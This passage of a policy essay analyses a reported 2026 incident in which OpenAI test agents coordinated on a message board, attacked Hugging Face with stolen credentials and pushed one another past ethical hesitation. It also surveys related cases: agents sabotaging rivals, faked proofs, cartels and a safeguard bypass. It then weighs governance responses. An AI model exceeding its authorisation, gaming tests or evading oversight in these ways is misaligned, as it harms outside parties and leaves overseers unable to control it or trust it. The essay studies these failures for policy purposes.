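Fortune (2026) reported in July that AI executives wanted more details. One asked whether the "top-level agent" knew about the hacking, or whether its subagents had drifted from its values. The agents had started as separate runs, and METR's report suggests that no top-level agent was in charge of them.

Naming the model as the actor explains some of what happened, but it leaves out a large part of the cause because the same weights can behave very differently. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a single unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. This helps explain why agents with different tasks reacted so similarly, and why they understood messages that looked too short to make sense. It doesn't explain why some agents found the message board, called the activity unethical and left. OpenAI also later tested how readily a model attacks infrastructure during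 ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

Treating each *instance* as the actor explains those differences better. Each had its own task, context and budget, and most seem to have joined because they were stuck. But this view has trouble explaining why some gave up their own chance of success. One agent with a very large remaining budget agreed to end its run early as an experiment, though it may have thought it had little to lose. It believed its record already contained evidence of cheating, and reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams, and suspects they carried this habit over to tests where they were supposed to work alone.

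The case for the *collective* is that the agents achieved things that METR doubts any of them could have achieved alone. They divided up the work and developed rules for pausing or vetoing one another's plans. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first complied. Projects could also outlast the instances that started them. The agent that set up the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task, and the newer agent gave hundreds of assignments to others.

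The collective was still a poor example of a group agent, which needs a reliable way of deciding what to do. Agents ignored requests to pause and overwrote each other's work. One gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead when nobody replied. Activity fell sharply after a large share of the runs stopped at once on 12 July, and METR couldn't establish why they stopped. The collective is nonetheless a much better candidate for collective agency than anything Hammond and colleagues knew of in 2025, although its members already had the aim that held the group together.

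The proportion that joined the attack also depends on which agents one counts. Among 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part. But OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the total. Anderson notes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The 90% figure therefore applies to agents that had already joined a group of cheats, and probably overstates how likely a typical agent would be to accept an invitation.

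### When a model knows the target is real

Like OpenAI's models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 has targeted real outsiders. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, announced that the model had attempted an attack through real open-source software during a security test. Anderson describes how it pressured the software's maintainer to accept malicious code. Its instances also co-ordinated across test runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, describes an earlier case, which Anthropic disclosed in April. The company learned that a version of Mythos it was using internally had gained unauthorised access when the model emailed a researcher who was having lunch in a park.

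An agent in a security test may think that everything it encounters is part of the exercise, and that mistake could excuse some of this behaviour. The excuse no longer holds once the agent sees evidence that it is doing real harm. If the mistake explained all of the behaviour, agents that recognised a real target should have left it alone.

OpenAI's agents often recognised limits on what they were allowed to do. One wrote that the user had authorised an attack only on the target server, not on Hugging Face. Another realised that a key it had found would let it restart or delete machines at Hugging Face. It decided not to do so because of the ethical risk, but kept using other stolen credentials. METR found no case in which an agent concluded that the intrusion was an intended part of the test.

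Ignorance therefore can't fully explain the Hugging Face incident. The agents' reasoning is also a reason for caution about studies such as *Utility Engineering*, which record what models say they would choose, because an agent's opinion of the attack was a poor guide to whether it would take part.

None of this reveals a standing goal, and agents can do drastic things without one. Anderson describes an experiment in which Anthropic told several agents to convert the same codebase into different programming languages. The agents tried to shut each other down and sabotaged rivals with self-replicating malware. Nobody had told them to use these methods, though a person had chosen every goal in the experiment.

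### How cheating spreads

OpenAI's agents clearly influenced one another. According to OpenAI, one agent was going to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face but stopped after reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted a message that told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. But we can't tell from this incident how large such effects were overall, because there was no comparable group of agents that never saw the messages.

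Anderson offers two explanations for the influence. Contact with the group may have made each agent behave worse, or the group may itself have been an agent with worse aims than its members. He cites Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone. He also cites Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found that the spread of bad behaviour between agents is currently easy to limit, though Anderson suspects that realistic spread is hard to simulate.

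If groups do behave worse than their members, a company that tests each agent alone may misjudge how the agents will behave in a team. Anderson notes that very few of the safety tests developers publish involve several agents.

Agents don't always follow the example of other agents. Google DeepMind told 100 agents working on mathematical proofs not to cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how one agent's trick for faking proofs spread through a shared library of accepted proofs. The group "solved" its remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. But tbreak, a technology site, reports that about 24% of the agents acted as whistleblowers by checking the fake proofs, warning others or filing complaints. They couldn't stop the cheating because they had no way to enforce the rules. The agent that found the trick also saved it in its memory for later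 runs, so a shortcut from one task could become something closer to a standing goal.

Anderson concludes that planners should worry more about many agents going wrong at once, even if none has a secret goal. If all the agents in a company read the same document or work on the same code, something in it could make them all go wrong together. A safety argument that relies on models having no consistent goals across tasks would not address this risk. He also argues that groups of rogue agents will tend to acquire more ambitious goals, because an agent with a more ambitious goal has more reason to recruit help. This second claim is more speculative, and he grants that the OpenAI agents stayed focused on their test.

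### Faulty incentives or early loss of control

A sceptic can explain most of the Hugging Face incident without treating the agents as a new kind of adversary. The agents' training had rewarded cheating, and OpenAI then gave them tasks that may have had no solution. It left off the monitoring it used elsewhere, which it estimates would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. An OpenAI team had also noticed agents using a message board and gaining internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in July didn't know what this meant.

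Containment was also weak. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Booth that a test environment isn't really sealed if it's connected to a service for downloading software. Khlaaf used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants, which often have no physical connection to the internet.

Anthropic's experience with a simulated business competition also supports this view. Claude models lied, formed cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic traced this behaviour to two kinds of training, one for running a business and one for resisting hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of the training of Claude Opus 4.8. If a developer can remove bad conduct by changing the training, it makes sense to look for the cause there.

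People who see the incident as an early loss of control can accept all of this. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing company Apollo Research, asked what to expect of much more powerful models if nobody can contain one at this level. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and one of its employees told Booth that similar, smaller incidents had been happening for a while and that nobody can patch everything a creative AI might do. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, described the incident as orders of magnitude larger and more complex than earlier documented cases, and warned that another such jump could be very dangerous.

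The alarmed reading is right that the danger is just as real when faulty incentives cause it. If training rewards a model for cheating, the model can still tend to cheat after the faulty task is gone. The usual safeguards reduce the problem but don't remove it. Suppose an agent without safeguards attacks outside systems in one run out of 20, and safeguards cut that rate a hundredfold, to one in 2,000. A company that starts 20,000 runs should still expect about ten attacks.

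As the sceptical reading holds, the incident is weak evidence for an AI that wants power for its own sake. The agents were trying to get a test score, many of them willingly ended their own runs, and all of them could have been stopped if staff had noticed in time. They also had a week of access to other people's computers, and an agent with a lasting aim of its own would have had better uses for that access than getting a test score.

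The two readings lead to different predictions. OpenAI says it is now training models to report impossible tasks or stop safely, and that it requires monitoring of tests of its most capable models. If bad incentives and poor containment were the main causes, these changes should make such break-ins rare. If the break-ins continue even among models that have learned to report an impossible task or stop safely, the sceptics will need another explanation.

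## What each picture asks governments and companies to prepare

After the break-in at Hugging Face, a government could have tightened testing of new models, made OpenAI pay for the damage, or required agents to identify themselves to the computers they use. People who expect one powerful agent will probably start with the models. People who expect tools will start with the companies that sell and use them, and people who worry about crowds of agents will want to see how the agents affect one another.

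| Picture | What the rules cover | Who acts | What triggers action | What goes wrong if the picture is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One agent** | The most capable models, and the computing power behind them | National or EU authorities, and the few companies that train such models | A model passes a capability test or a computing threshold | Officials delay useful models, and miss harm from ordinary products |
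| **Tools** | Uses of AI, such as lending, medicine or travel | Sector regulators, courts and the companies that use AI | A product enters a risky use or harms someone | An agent escapes during testing, before there is a product to regulate |
| **Interacting agents** | Agents' identities, transactions and shared platforms | Platforms, banks, cloud companies and standards bodies | Many agents behave oddly together, or someone reports an incident | People give up privacy and pay for checks they didn't need, or one very capable agent evades the checks |

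So far, the European Union and the United States have done the most about AI models, a fair amount about how they are used, and very little about how agents interact.

### Checking models before release

A dangerous model is easiest to stop before anyone outside the company can run it. To stop it then, a regulator has to know which models to examine and be able to test them and act on the results.

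The EU has most of this in law. The European Commission says companies must tell it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and must assess and reduce the "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms, that the model could cause. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also ask for source code and appoint outside experts to run the tests, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office prefers to settle problems in technical talks with companies and reserves these powers for when talks fail.

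Deciding which models count as the most advanced is difficult. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ computing operations to train. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that OpenAI released its o1 model that same month, along with the much smaller o1-mini. The small model beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, yet it almost certainly fell below the threshold. Both models did better when they spent longer on a question, and a training threshold doesn't count the computing used to answer questions.

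It isn't clear what computing counts as training. A company may restart a failed run or use one model to generate training data for another. If a model keeps learning after release, all the computing its customers use might count too. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a legislature could answer such questions, but they expect states to answer them differently and companies to design models that stay just under the threshold.

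A capability test avoids this by measuring what a model can do. The United States chose one in *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their skill at cyberattacks. Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no mandatory licence. Because the tests measure only skill at cyberattacks, a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing biological viruses might not be covered.

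The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other gaps. A major developer could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or 30 days could be too short to find the problem. Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed in May to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

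### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

Ten days after the order, the government used stronger powers than those in the voluntary scheme. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while only a few trusted partners could use Mythos. On 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

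*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's account. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models and found that even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models, could write the same exploit. The company still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable returned the next day. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

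Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem look minor. But if its comparison is right, the government took a model away from everyone because of something people could already do with weaker ones. A sensible trigger would depend on how much a model adds to what is already available. Anthropic and several other companies are drafting a scale of this kind, which would score a method of getting round safeguards by how much capability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it works for, and how easy it is to use and to find. The Amazon method would presumably score low on capability.

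On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration reportedly cleared a wider launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing. That seems fair because, although no law required OpenAI to ask permission, it had just seen what could happen to a company that launched without it.

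The administration reportedly completed its framework in August and declined to publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said in October that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would matter to bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, which tests American models. Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress gives the example of officials who let one political party use a new model before an election and refuse the other.

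A check before release would probably not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI hadn't released. To catch that kind of problem, someone has to look at what companies do with models internally.

### Sector rules, liability and resilience

If AI systems are tools, governments can rely much more on laws they already have. A travel agent that hides a booking fee breaks the same consumer rules whether it is a person or a program, and the officials who know most about hidden fees already work for a consumer agency. New rules are needed only where AI changes the risk, such as when one faulty program can reject loan applicants at a thousand banks.

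The EU's AI Act covers such uses as well as models, but most of its rules for these uses take effect later. Rules for high-risk uses in areas such as education, biometrics and migration start in December 2027, and those for AI in physical products in August 2028, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). Both dates are the result of a postponement, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. For more than a year, then, the EU will be able to fine the developer of a leading model for failing to assess the model's risks, while the Act's main rules for a school that uses AI to grade exams will not yet be in force.

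Courts can act sooner, because liability doesn't always need a new law. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible after the chatbot on its website misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Air Canada was the *deployer*, the organisation that puts an AI system to use, as opposed to the developer that trains it.

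Liability matters because it changes which precautions are worth paying for. Suppose a travel company's agent makes mistakes that cost customers $50,000 a year, and a $20,000 check would prevent 80% of the loss. The check saves customers $40,000, so it is clearly worthwhile overall. But if the company has to repay only a share $s$ of customers' losses, it will buy the check only when

$$40{,}000\,s > 20{,}000,$$

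that is, when it bears more than half the loss. If most customers never notice the mistakes or don't bother to complain, it won't.

The travel company can limit what its agent may buy, but it can't retrain the model, so the developer has to bear some of the liability too. A small company may also go bankrupt before it has paid for a large accident, which is a reason to require insurance. Aguirre would use liability for a different purpose, to give companies a financial reason to keep building tools. He would pair his strict liability for highly autonomous, general and intelligent systems with a "safe harbour", a legal exemption, for developers of more limited ones.

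Narayanan and Kapoor centre their advice to governments on *resilience*, which means limiting the damage when prevention fails. A hospital that can restore its records from an offline copy within a day loses one day's work, whether the attacker was a criminal, a badly supervised agent or a thousand agents working together. Executive Order 14409 made some of this US policy. It told the government's cybersecurity agency to help bodies such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defences. It also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure work together to find software flaws and distribute fixes.

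The order provided no new money for this. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury hadn't specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. Resilience also helps least against harms that nobody recovers from, which are the ones people who expect a single powerful agent fear most.

### Whether one body could govern intelligence

In *AGI considered as a collection of complex "things"*, Krier complained that policymakers who picture AGI as one creature want a single "FDA" for it, like the US agency that decides whether companies may sell a medicine. Krier argued that the economy and the bureaucracy have no single regulator or set of safety rules, that intelligence won't either, and that policymakers should look at different markets, sectors and products instead.

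He is right about uses. A medicine has a stated purpose, so officials can test whether it treats a particular illness at a particular dose. A general model may draft a will, price a boat's insurance and book a flight within the same minute, and no agency has the staff to judge whether it does all of these well.

Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms that develop the most advanced AI, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. They propose regulating those firms instead of particular models or uses. The rules would apply to any company whose yearly spending on AI research or computing passed a certain level. The rules could cover practices that testing a finished model would not reveal, such as how the company protects its secrets and whether it watches for insiders who might sabotage its safety systems.

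Ball and Ramakrishnan's precedents include financial services and insurance, which partly answer Krier's comparison. No one regulates the whole economy, but large banks have supervisors, who examine their accounts and internal controls without approving every loan. Similarly, a supervisor could have asked OpenAI in June 2026 whether its test environments were sealed, without needing to judge whether its models gave good legal advice. Krier, who also wants people to test models, doesn't rule this out. He mainly objects to expecting one body to do everything.

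The United States now has a voluntary version of company supervision. In September, six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they have since accepted. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. No deadline requires the auditors to finish their work, so a company could meet every deadline before anyone outside it had learned anything about its safety.

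People who want firmer supervision disagree about who should do it. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that Congress should define each agency's job by law rather than appoint a single lead for AI. It would give CAISI the main role in evaluating models, which the executive order gave to intelligence and cyber-defence agencies. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the Anthropic episode shows the voluntary approach failing, and calls for the kind of formal body that the executive order disclaims. It also warns that each unpredictable pause in access to American models pushes customers towards cheaper Chinese models that are nearly as good. Both proposals would at least replace a sudden order with a procedure that companies could plan for.

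Supervising a few developers works only while those developers control the best models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) observes that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights, although governments can still use export controls at certain points in the supply chain. A rule based on spending would also miss someone who downloaded a strong open model, gave it inexpensive extra training and released it as an agent with no owner.

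### Knowing whose agent it is

Suppose a hotel receives 400 bookings in a minute, all from AI agents. The agents might belong to 400 travellers, to one competitor trying to fill the hotel with false bookings, or to nobody. The hotel can't tell which, and testing each agent's model wouldn't help. An *agent identifier* would help because, like a car's number plate, it would let the hotel trace each agent to someone responsible for it.

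European law already has a much simpler requirement. Since August 2026, chatbots and similar systems have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). This disclosure does not tell users whose system it is.

Ball, who expects agents without owners to arrive whatever governments do, has proposed a much more ambitious system. Every agent would have a permanent identifier, like an American's Social Security number, and people would need identifiers too. Anyone dealing with an agent that worked for someone could see that it had a responsible owner. In the hotel's case, 400 bookings under one owner's name would be an obvious warning.

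Ball would also give identifiers to agents that have no owner. Those that obeyed the law could work and trade. If an agent committed crimes, banks would freeze its assets and legitimate businesses would refuse to deal with it. He thinks a complete ban on ownerless agents would make matters worse, as he believes the War on Drugs did, because an agent that can't earn money legally has more reason to steal it. He would still restrict what ownerless agents could do, especially buying property and operating physical machines. For example, only an agent with a responsible human behind it might be allowed to drive a bulldozer.

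Ball hasn't settled whether the identifier should belong to the model or to each running instance. If a million agents run on one model and 100 of them commit fraud, blacklisting the model shuts out 999,900 that did nothing wrong. Ball accepts that the threshold for blacklisting a model would have to be higher than a single crime, but he likes that collective punishment would give AI systems a reason to make the successors they help train behave well. If each instance has its own identifier, a blacklisted agent can start a fresh copy of itself and apply for a new identifier. Identifiers would then have to cost something, perhaps a deposit like the bond in the market that Tomašev and colleagues propose as one of their four layers of defence.

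The scheme also threatens privacy, because people as well as agents would need identifiers. Ball wants to keep anonymous speech, including anonymous social-media accounts, but would end anonymity for anyone who rents large amounts of computing power or orders synthetic DNA. That limit is reasonable, but a government that could connect every purchase to a person would be tempted to end anonymity more widely. Ball doubts that the federal government could build the system well or that Americans would trust it to do so. He thinks a company or non-profit that doesn't exist yet may have to build it, and says nobody is close to building the necessary infrastructure.

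Criminals would also look for ways around the scheme. An agent might steal an identifier or pay someone to pose as its owner. If it paid someone, the scheme would still help, because investigators would have a person to question.

### Reporting what went wrong

Incident reporting needs much less new technology. A company that noticed its agents leaving messages for one another could warn other companies before their agents did the same. If OpenAI had told an outside body about the message board its staff noticed in May 2026, someone else would have had a chance to connect it with the trouble in July.

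The EU requires reports of serious incidents, but a company may be able to argue that this doesn't cover trouble caused by a research model during the company's own tests. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act defines a "serious incident" only for AI *systems*, which are set up for particular uses, and not for the underlying models. In the United States, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI has said that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and has called for mandatory reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents, and more information about how companies use their models internally.

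Governments have mostly offered voluntary guidance on agents, such as Singapore's 2026 framework for agentic AI and the standards the United States has begun to develop. Testing how agents from different companies behave together is still largely a proposal. SIPRI suggests secure, neutral test environments where models from several companies could interact, with bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union helping to organise them. Companies would have good reason to stay away, since rivals might learn their agents' weaknesses, so such tests will probably need a legal requirement or a host that all the companies trust.

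### Acting before anyone settles the dispute

A government doesn't need to know which picture is correct before it acts. Imagine a measure that costs $1 billion and would halve a loss of $20 billion. If the loss would otherwise occur, the measure saves $10 billion. In billions of dollars, it is worth taking when the probability $p$ of the loss satisfies

$$p \times 0.5 \times 20 > 1,$$

which means whenever $p$ is above 10%. Someone who puts the risk at 15% and someone who puts it at 60% disagree a great deal, but both should pay for the measure.

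The case is stronger for measures that work under several pictures, because the pictures' probabilities add up. Suppose there is a 4% chance that the loss comes from a single agent with its own goals, a 7% chance that it comes from badly controlled tools, and a 7% chance that it comes from interacting agents, with no overlap. A measure that works only against the single agent isn't worth its price, because 4% is below the threshold. A measure that halves the loss whatever the cause addresses a total risk of 18%. Rejecting any one of the three pictures would still leave a risk of at least 11%, which is enough to justify paying for that measure.

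These results depend heavily on how well the measure works. If it prevented only 5% of the loss, it would save at most $1 billion, even if the loss were certain, and would never be worth more than it cost. Evidence about whether incident reporting or audits reduce harm may therefore be more useful to a government than a better forecast about AGI.

The method is also less helpful when the possible loss is very large. For a loss of $20 trillion, the break-even probability falls to 0.01%, and people can rarely tell a risk that small from zero. Almost any precaution then looks worthwhile, including precautions that contradict one another.

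A measure that helps under one picture can also do harm under another. Suppose restricting open-weight models costs $1 billion and halves the $20 billion loss if it was coming, but does another $4 billion of damage if it wasn't, because small firms and hospitals lose models they could have run and inspected themselves. The restriction is worthwhile only if

$$10p > 1 + 4(1-p),$$

so $p$ must be above about 36%. People who put the risk at 15% and at 60% now have a real disagreement about what to do.

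### Common ground and conflicts

Better cyber-defence, incident reporting and outside checks on the largest developers make sense under all three pictures. A patched server is harder to break into, whoever the attacker is. Reports from inside companies might reveal a model with a lasting goal of its own, a careless testing team, or agents that behave well alone and badly together, and nobody has to decide in advance which to look for. Regular drills in shutting down agents also make sense under all three, though they do nothing about an agent whose owner has already lost control of it.

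Openness is much harder to agree on. If one very capable model could do irreversible harm, publishing its weights is a mistake no one can undo, since every copy would have to be found and deleted. If AI systems are tools, open weights let customers leave a dominant supplier and researchers look for faults. If AI systems are interacting agents, open weights make it easier to run an agent that no company can switch off, but also easier to avoid depending on one model and its blind spots. Ball argues that ownerless agents are coming anyway, so people may need more open models to defend themselves.

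Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. If so, a plan that depends on keeping weights secret needs a fallback for when somebody publishes them.

The three groups disagree just as sharply about bans on autonomy. Aguirre would enforce his caps on computing partly through security features built into chips, and would keep the caps until people understand how to build more independent systems safely. He thinks enforcement is feasible because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. If a single agent could escape human control, the caps would be worth the years of useful work lost. If agents remain tools, the caps would stop companies from building products they could have controlled with less drastic measures, such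 as spending limits and restricted access. If many agents without owners are already running on ordinary rented servers, the caps would mostly restrict the companies that obey them, while Ball's scheme would at least give some of the agents a reason to register.

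## Is "preparing for AGI" too coarse to guide policy?

The objection to "preparing for AGI" is that it gives nobody a task they could finish or fail. If a prime minister told every department and regulator to prepare for AGI, the official who supervises banks would have to guess what this meant for her. She could hire two machine-learning experts, publish a strategy and report that she was prepared, and nobody could show that she was wrong.

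Krier's posts contain part of this argument, but the rest comes mainly from other people. In November 2025 he described governing AI as "a continuous sociopolitical struggle" rather than a single proof of safety before a launch. This fits his objection to a single regulator for AI, but he isn't against preparing.

### Why a plan for AGI may give nobody a task

*AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter AI Snake Oil, contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project's staff knew they had succeeded when the bomb exploded, and it affected the war almost at once. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AGI to have no such obvious or immediate effects. They argue that if a company announced it had built AGI, businesses and governments would have no reason to act differently.

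People already disagree about whether AGI has arrived. The economist Tyler Cowen thought he had seen it in OpenAI's o3 model in 2025. By July 2026, in a talk at Google DeepMind called *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, he doubted that the concept was well defined and preferred to think of a continuum (Cowen, 2026). *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) criticises a commentary in *Nature* that declared AGI had arrived in language models. Krier told Benzell and Fradkin that he disagreed with people who say we have AGI today. If a government had promised to act when AGI arrived, it would have had to act in 2025 or early 2026, or would still be waiting, depending on whom it believed.

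A better definition of AGI might not help. Kapoor and Narayanan sort existing definitions into three kinds and find a flaw in each. Some depend on AI's effects, such as whether it outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Those effects depend on the world as well as the system, since an AI can't do a medical researcher's job if nobody lets it run trials on patients. Krier made the same objection to Benzell and Fradkin, pointing out that under such a definition a ban on the technology would mean that AGI didn't exist. An official using this kind of definition could recognize AGI only after its effects appeared. Other definitions depend on what happens inside the system, such as whether it really understands causes, which is very hard to observe, so an official might never be sure whether a system met them. The most common kind uses test scores, which could easily mislead an official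 because companies can train for a test without making anything useful.

AI abilities arrive unevenly. Kapoor and Narayanan imagined a much improved o3 that played superhuman chess by downloading a chess program, yet still couldn't learn a new skill from experience without further training. A bank supervisor needs to know when agents can start payments reliably, and a health regulator needs to know when they can read scans. These dates needn't be close together, and neither has to coincide with any date for AGI. In the same essay, Kapoor and Narayanan noted that nobody had yet released a useful travel-booking agent. Consumers can now subscribe to agents that make purchases for them, although there was no agreement that AGI had arrived when these agents became available.

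An ability's effects then depend on how people use it. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI's economic effects to take decades, as those of electricity and computers did, because companies must build products, retrain staff and reorganise. That now looks too slow for consumer products, given how quickly people signed up for Meta's Muse agents, but it is more plausible for institutions. Cowen says the United States took 40 years to distribute electricity well, and he expects strong AI to take less than that but more than a year or two. Krier also expects AI to spread faster than electricity, though he noted that parts of the German and British governments still use fax machines. A single plan for AGI would have to cover both consumers who adopt agents quickly and institutions that adopt them slowly.

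Finally, laws give duties and powers to particular bodies. A bank supervisor can make a bank hold more cash but can't make a hospital keep paper records. Krier said that part of his job is looking at who is liable for an agent's actions, which involves asking what existing law says, what happens if something goes wrong and which factors matter. A court or an insurer could use the answers, but could do little with a finding that AGI was five years away.

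Together, these steps make a strong case against using AGI as a *trigger* for action, but a weaker one against using it as a heading for more specific work. "Pandemic" is also a broad heading, and it is useful as long as someone is responsible for specific tasks under it, such as buying masks.

### What the label does to research and politics

Some researchers make similar complaints about AGI as a goal for their own field. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, list six "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse. They wrote for scientists, but several of the traps apply to governments too.

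One problem is the *illusion of consensus*, in which people assume they share a goal because they use the same word. An industry ministry might prepare for AGI by subsidising chips while a labour ministry prepares by redesigning unemployment benefits. Both would report progress on the same plan, and neither would notice that subsidising chips could make redesigning benefits more urgent.

Another trap is *generality debt*, by analogy with the "technical debt" that programmers build up when they put off fixing bad code. Researchers who expect a system to be general can put off deciding what it is for. A government can make the same mistake by calling a hospital system "AGI-ready" without deciding which wards must keep running if the software fails, which leaves someone to decide during the failure.

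Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call a third trap the *goal lottery*, in which incentives or luck lead people to adopt a goal with little merit. They give OpenAI's definition as an example, because it reduces many social questions to economic value. Kapoor and Narayanan say that AI companies have reasons to declare some system an AGI, since the promise of building one may be supporting their valuations. If such a declaration triggered a law, the companies would have a strong reason to make it early or late, depending on whether the law helped them.

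Blili-Hamelin and colleagues propose setting more goals, making them more specific, and including more kinds of people in choosing them. But they also say that privacy and fairness are contested concepts, and that disagreement about them can be healthy. This weakens the complaint about definitions of AGI. Governments regulate privacy without having settled what it is, because their laws define "personal data" and assign a named authority to protect it. AGI needn't be a clearer concept than privacy to be useful in policy, but somebody has to define similarly specific terms in law and assign responsibility for them.

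Other critics go further. *Artificial General Intelligence (2025)*, an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, calls AGI "the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance" in its subtitle. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the promise of imminent AGI is skewing many debates about how AI affects society. For example, officials who believe a machine will soon cure cancer may find it hard to deny its developer a power station.

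A survey by AAAI, a scientific society for AI, is sometimes cited on this side. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* reports that 77% of the experts polled would prioritize designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over directly pursuing AGI. But this is a view about what researchers should build, and someone could hold it and still want governments to prepare for AGI in case others build it anyway.

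Ben Buchanan, a senior adviser on AI in the Biden White House, has tried to persuade policymakers to take seriously the possibility of transformative AI before 2030. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* raises the question of what taking it seriously would mean. The political problem is that a warning can get an official's attention without giving that official anything to act on.

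### What the general view adds

The fullest defence of broad preparation is *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. To deal with the problem of definition, they define AGI as performance at least as good as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A MINT Research presentation recommends the same approach to people who get stuck on terminology: "just spell it out up front."

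MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument is about speed. Worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total mental work AI systems can do grows more than 500 times as fast. Suppose people do 100 units of research a year and AI does 1. If human effort grows by 5% a year and AI's grows tenfold, then after two years people do about 110 units and AI does 100. After three, people do about 116 and AI does 1,000. Research would seem to carry on much as before, then accelerate suddenly. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

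They illustrate the danger by imagining that the last century had happened ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. People wouldn't have thought or acted any faster, so it would have been like living through the century at its normal pace while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

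This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to prepare sector by sector. Suppose a regulator needs 18 months to write a rule and bring it into force. If a new AI ability that matters to its sector arrives every three years, the regulator has time to spare. If abilities arrive ten times as fast, there is a new one every 3.6 months, and five have arrived by the time the first rule takes effect.

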